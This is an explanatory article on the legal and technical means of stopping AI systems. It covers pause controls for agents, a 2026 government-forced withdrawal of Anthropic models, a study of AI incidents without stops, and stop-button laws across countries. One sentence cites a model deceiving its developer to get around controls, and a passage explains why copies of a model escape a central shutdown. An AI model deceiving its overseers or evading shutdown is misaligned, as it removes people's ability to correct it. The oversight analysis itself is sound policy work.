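For an agent that handles a team's email, a shared pause button could hold back every new action at once. Only the owner could resume the run, after logging in, and the agent should have no way to lift the pause. A malicious colleague could still press the button repeatedly, so the program should record who pressed it and let the owner withdraw that person's access.

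The person who pauses the agent also needs confirmation that the request was received. When smoke filled an Underground carriage at London's Holland Park station in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm and saw almost no response. About thirteen people, including children, climbed out onto the track. The alarm had worked as designed, but nobody told the passengers that anyone had received it.

### Perez's four questions

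Perez, a law professor, treats stopping as a matter of institutions as well as devices. He asks four questions about any stop:

1. What can people stop, at which point in the system, how quickly, and at what risk of further harm?
2. Who may order the stop, under what conditions and over whose objection?
3. What evidence is enough to justify it?
4. Whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence?

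Anyone may press an escalator's stop button, and any bystander can see and judge the danger. It was much less clear who could order a stop and what the law required when Anthropic withdrew two AI models in June 2026. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using that model and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone.

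Anthropic clearly had the technical means to stop access, but the other three questions were in dispute. No US law specifically covers stopping an AI system, so the government used export-control powers. It pointed to a way of bypassing the safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known. Access returned in stages, the last on July 1, after the company trained a filter that blocked the bypass.

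In that case, one company could cut off the models. Stopping an agent built on such a model is harder, because several companies may each control part of it:

| Who | What they can halt | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's output | Tool calls that the agent's program has already issued |
| Deployer (the company that puts the agent to use) | The agent's access to tools, and often its program | The model for its other users; work already handed to other services |
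| Infrastructure operator | Servers or electricity | A copy of the program that someone starts elsewhere; changes already made in other systems |

The person who notices the danger may not work for any of them. For example, a bank may see that its agent is making bad transfers, but it can't inspect the model or stop other banks from using it.

Perez found no law that obliges the companies behind an agent to cooperate when someone has to stop it. He compares this with the response to Conficker, a malicious program that began spreading between computers in 2008. Security firms, internet providers and the organizations that manage web addresses formed a voluntary group to contain it. One participant said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do."

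### What was missing when nothing stopped the system

Perez's study of the AI Incident Database found that nothing stopped the system in 80 percent of 1,213 incidents. It also examines whether legal authority or technical means were missing. He started with the 1,480 incidents in the database in May 2026, set aside 80 to develop his questions, and excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified the incidents without access to each other's answers.

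Company decisions accounted for 76 of the 241 stops, government orders for 58, court orders for 41, cutoffs by platforms or cloud providers for 34, and built-in technical stops for the rest.

Among the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody had one available but didn't use it in 340. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but something was missing. Perez called the gap legal if the means existed but nobody had the authority to require their use, and technical if someone would have had to build the means first. The missing element differed sharply by type of harm:

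| Type of harm | Legal gap | Technical gap | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Total | 506 | 126 | 80% |

The overall legal share depends heavily on one rule. Perez decided in advance to count deepfakes and similar content on platforms as legal gaps, because he thought the main thing missing was a duty to remove them. Both AI models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. Counting all 249 as technical gaps instead would cut the legal share from 80 to 41 percent. The models agreed in only 60 percent of incidents on whether a stop was feasible. Even when they agreed, they could both be wrong. Perez reviewed 24 such cases, mostly harder ones, and changed five.

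Among systems that acted with little supervision, 30 of 35 gaps were technical. This suggests that if a new law had given someone the power to order a stop, there would often have been no working way to carry out the order. But 23 of those 30 cases involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, so they are weak evidence about an agent that manages email or databases.

Systems of this kind were also stopped more often, in 32 percent of incidents compared with 18 percent for the least autonomous tools. Perez can't tell whether this is because institutions were more wary of these systems or because the systems posed greater risks.

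### What the law requires

Perez also examined forty laws, standards and company policies, and found binding stop requirements in only seven: the EU AI Act, two Korean laws, two sets of Chinese rules, Vietnam's AI law and a California law. Some of these requirements have little to do with halting a dangerous system. The California law, for instance, requires a company to revoke a customer's license within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has disabled the labeling of AI-generated content. Only the EU act, one of the Korean laws and the Vietnamese law provide a way to stop a system in operation.

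Under Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The supplier must build this in. Under a separate article, the deployer must suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. No public authority may operate the stop itself, and the act doesn't define a safe state. The stop-button clause sets no times in seconds, unlike the regulations for automated cars, and gives no acceptable failure rate.

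These duties don't apply yet. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk obligations to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system. It also points out that an agent is high-risk only if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its intended use is in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. An email agent like Summer Yue's would probably not be high-risk.

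In Korea, the head of any central government agency can ask a company to activate an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the company must comply unless it has good cause not to. However, the science minister can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function, so an official could request a shutdown that a company cannot carry out. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, provides for research into how to build the function but does not fix this problem.

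After a serious incident, Vietnam's law (in force since March 2026) requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall the system and lets the authorities order a suspension themselves.

The United States has no comparable law. California and New York require developers to report certain serious incidents, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but neither state's law lets officials interrupt the model. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required a "full shutdown" capability.

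The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users, suspend a particular pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to take these steps in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill had not passed by late November and that Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted Congress to approve it before the new members took office.

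Senator John Kennedy proposed a separate kill switch bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. In September he asked the Senate to advance it by unanimous consent, but the attempt failed (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). A single objection can defeat such a request, so the failure doesn't show how a majority would have voted. Talks on a broader bipartisan AI safety bill had also stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

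### The case for a legal power to stop AI

Companies have an interest in keeping their products running, and Perez found that none of the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI provides for halting a model already in use. A legal duty would make companies build a way to stop their models before anyone needs it, and a legal power would let officials act when a company refuses.

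A further argument, drawn from the Anthropic case, is that governments might stop AI systems whether or not a law provides for it. The Commerce Department relied on a power over foreign access, so everyone lost access. A law written for stopping AI systems could require officials to name the dangerous activity, give reasons and leave other uses alone. Perez proposes such limits for emergency orders, along with an expiry date, prompt review and stated conditions for resuming. He would also apply the orders to companies that supply computing power or connect agents to their tools.

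### Wrongful stops and copies out of reach

The main objection is that a wrongful stop can harm many people who did nothing dangerous. If hospitals and power companies depend on one model, shutting it down could put lives at risk. Even officials with good reason to act may order too broad a stop. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the US government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A court blocked the order because officials had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. Officials who shut down a whole model could similarly assume that all its uses are as dangerous as the one that caused concern.

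A national stop would need much stronger authentication than a team's pause button because it would be a more attractive target. A stranger disabled one agent by using a false display name, but someone who impersonated the authority in charge of a national stop could cut off a model with hundreds of millions of users.

Another objection is that a large model may run in many data centers at once. Cutting the power to one building achieves little if the developer's software sends requests to another. The developer can solve this problem with a central control that makes every data center reject requests, provided the control still reaches them all. The control can't stop copies that somebody has stolen or downloaded. The vetoed California bill accordingly covered only versions of the model under the developer's control.

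Officials would also have trouble confirming a permanent shutdown, because a company can copy a model quickly. When the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models in 2021, the agency relied on the company's sworn statement that it had deleted them.

These objections apply more strongly to a broad power to order stops than to a duty to be able to carry them out. If a company can stop one user, one kind of activity or one agent, officials have an alternative to shutting down everything. The duty is also easier to check, because an inspector could ask for a live drill and measure how long the agent keeps acting. The duty does little about copies outside the developer's control, but it would still cover most agents that could cause harm through a hosted model.

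The AI Kill Switch Act would provide some protection against wrongful orders. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, get a decision within five days, and then go to court, but it would have to obey in the meantime. During that time, an online shop could lose sales, or a hospital could have to treat patients without a system its staff rely on. The bill would have officials consider requiring backups for such cases. But it sets no time limit on a shutdown order and no conditions for restarting the model, so a company could fix the fault and still not know what it had to prove before restarting.
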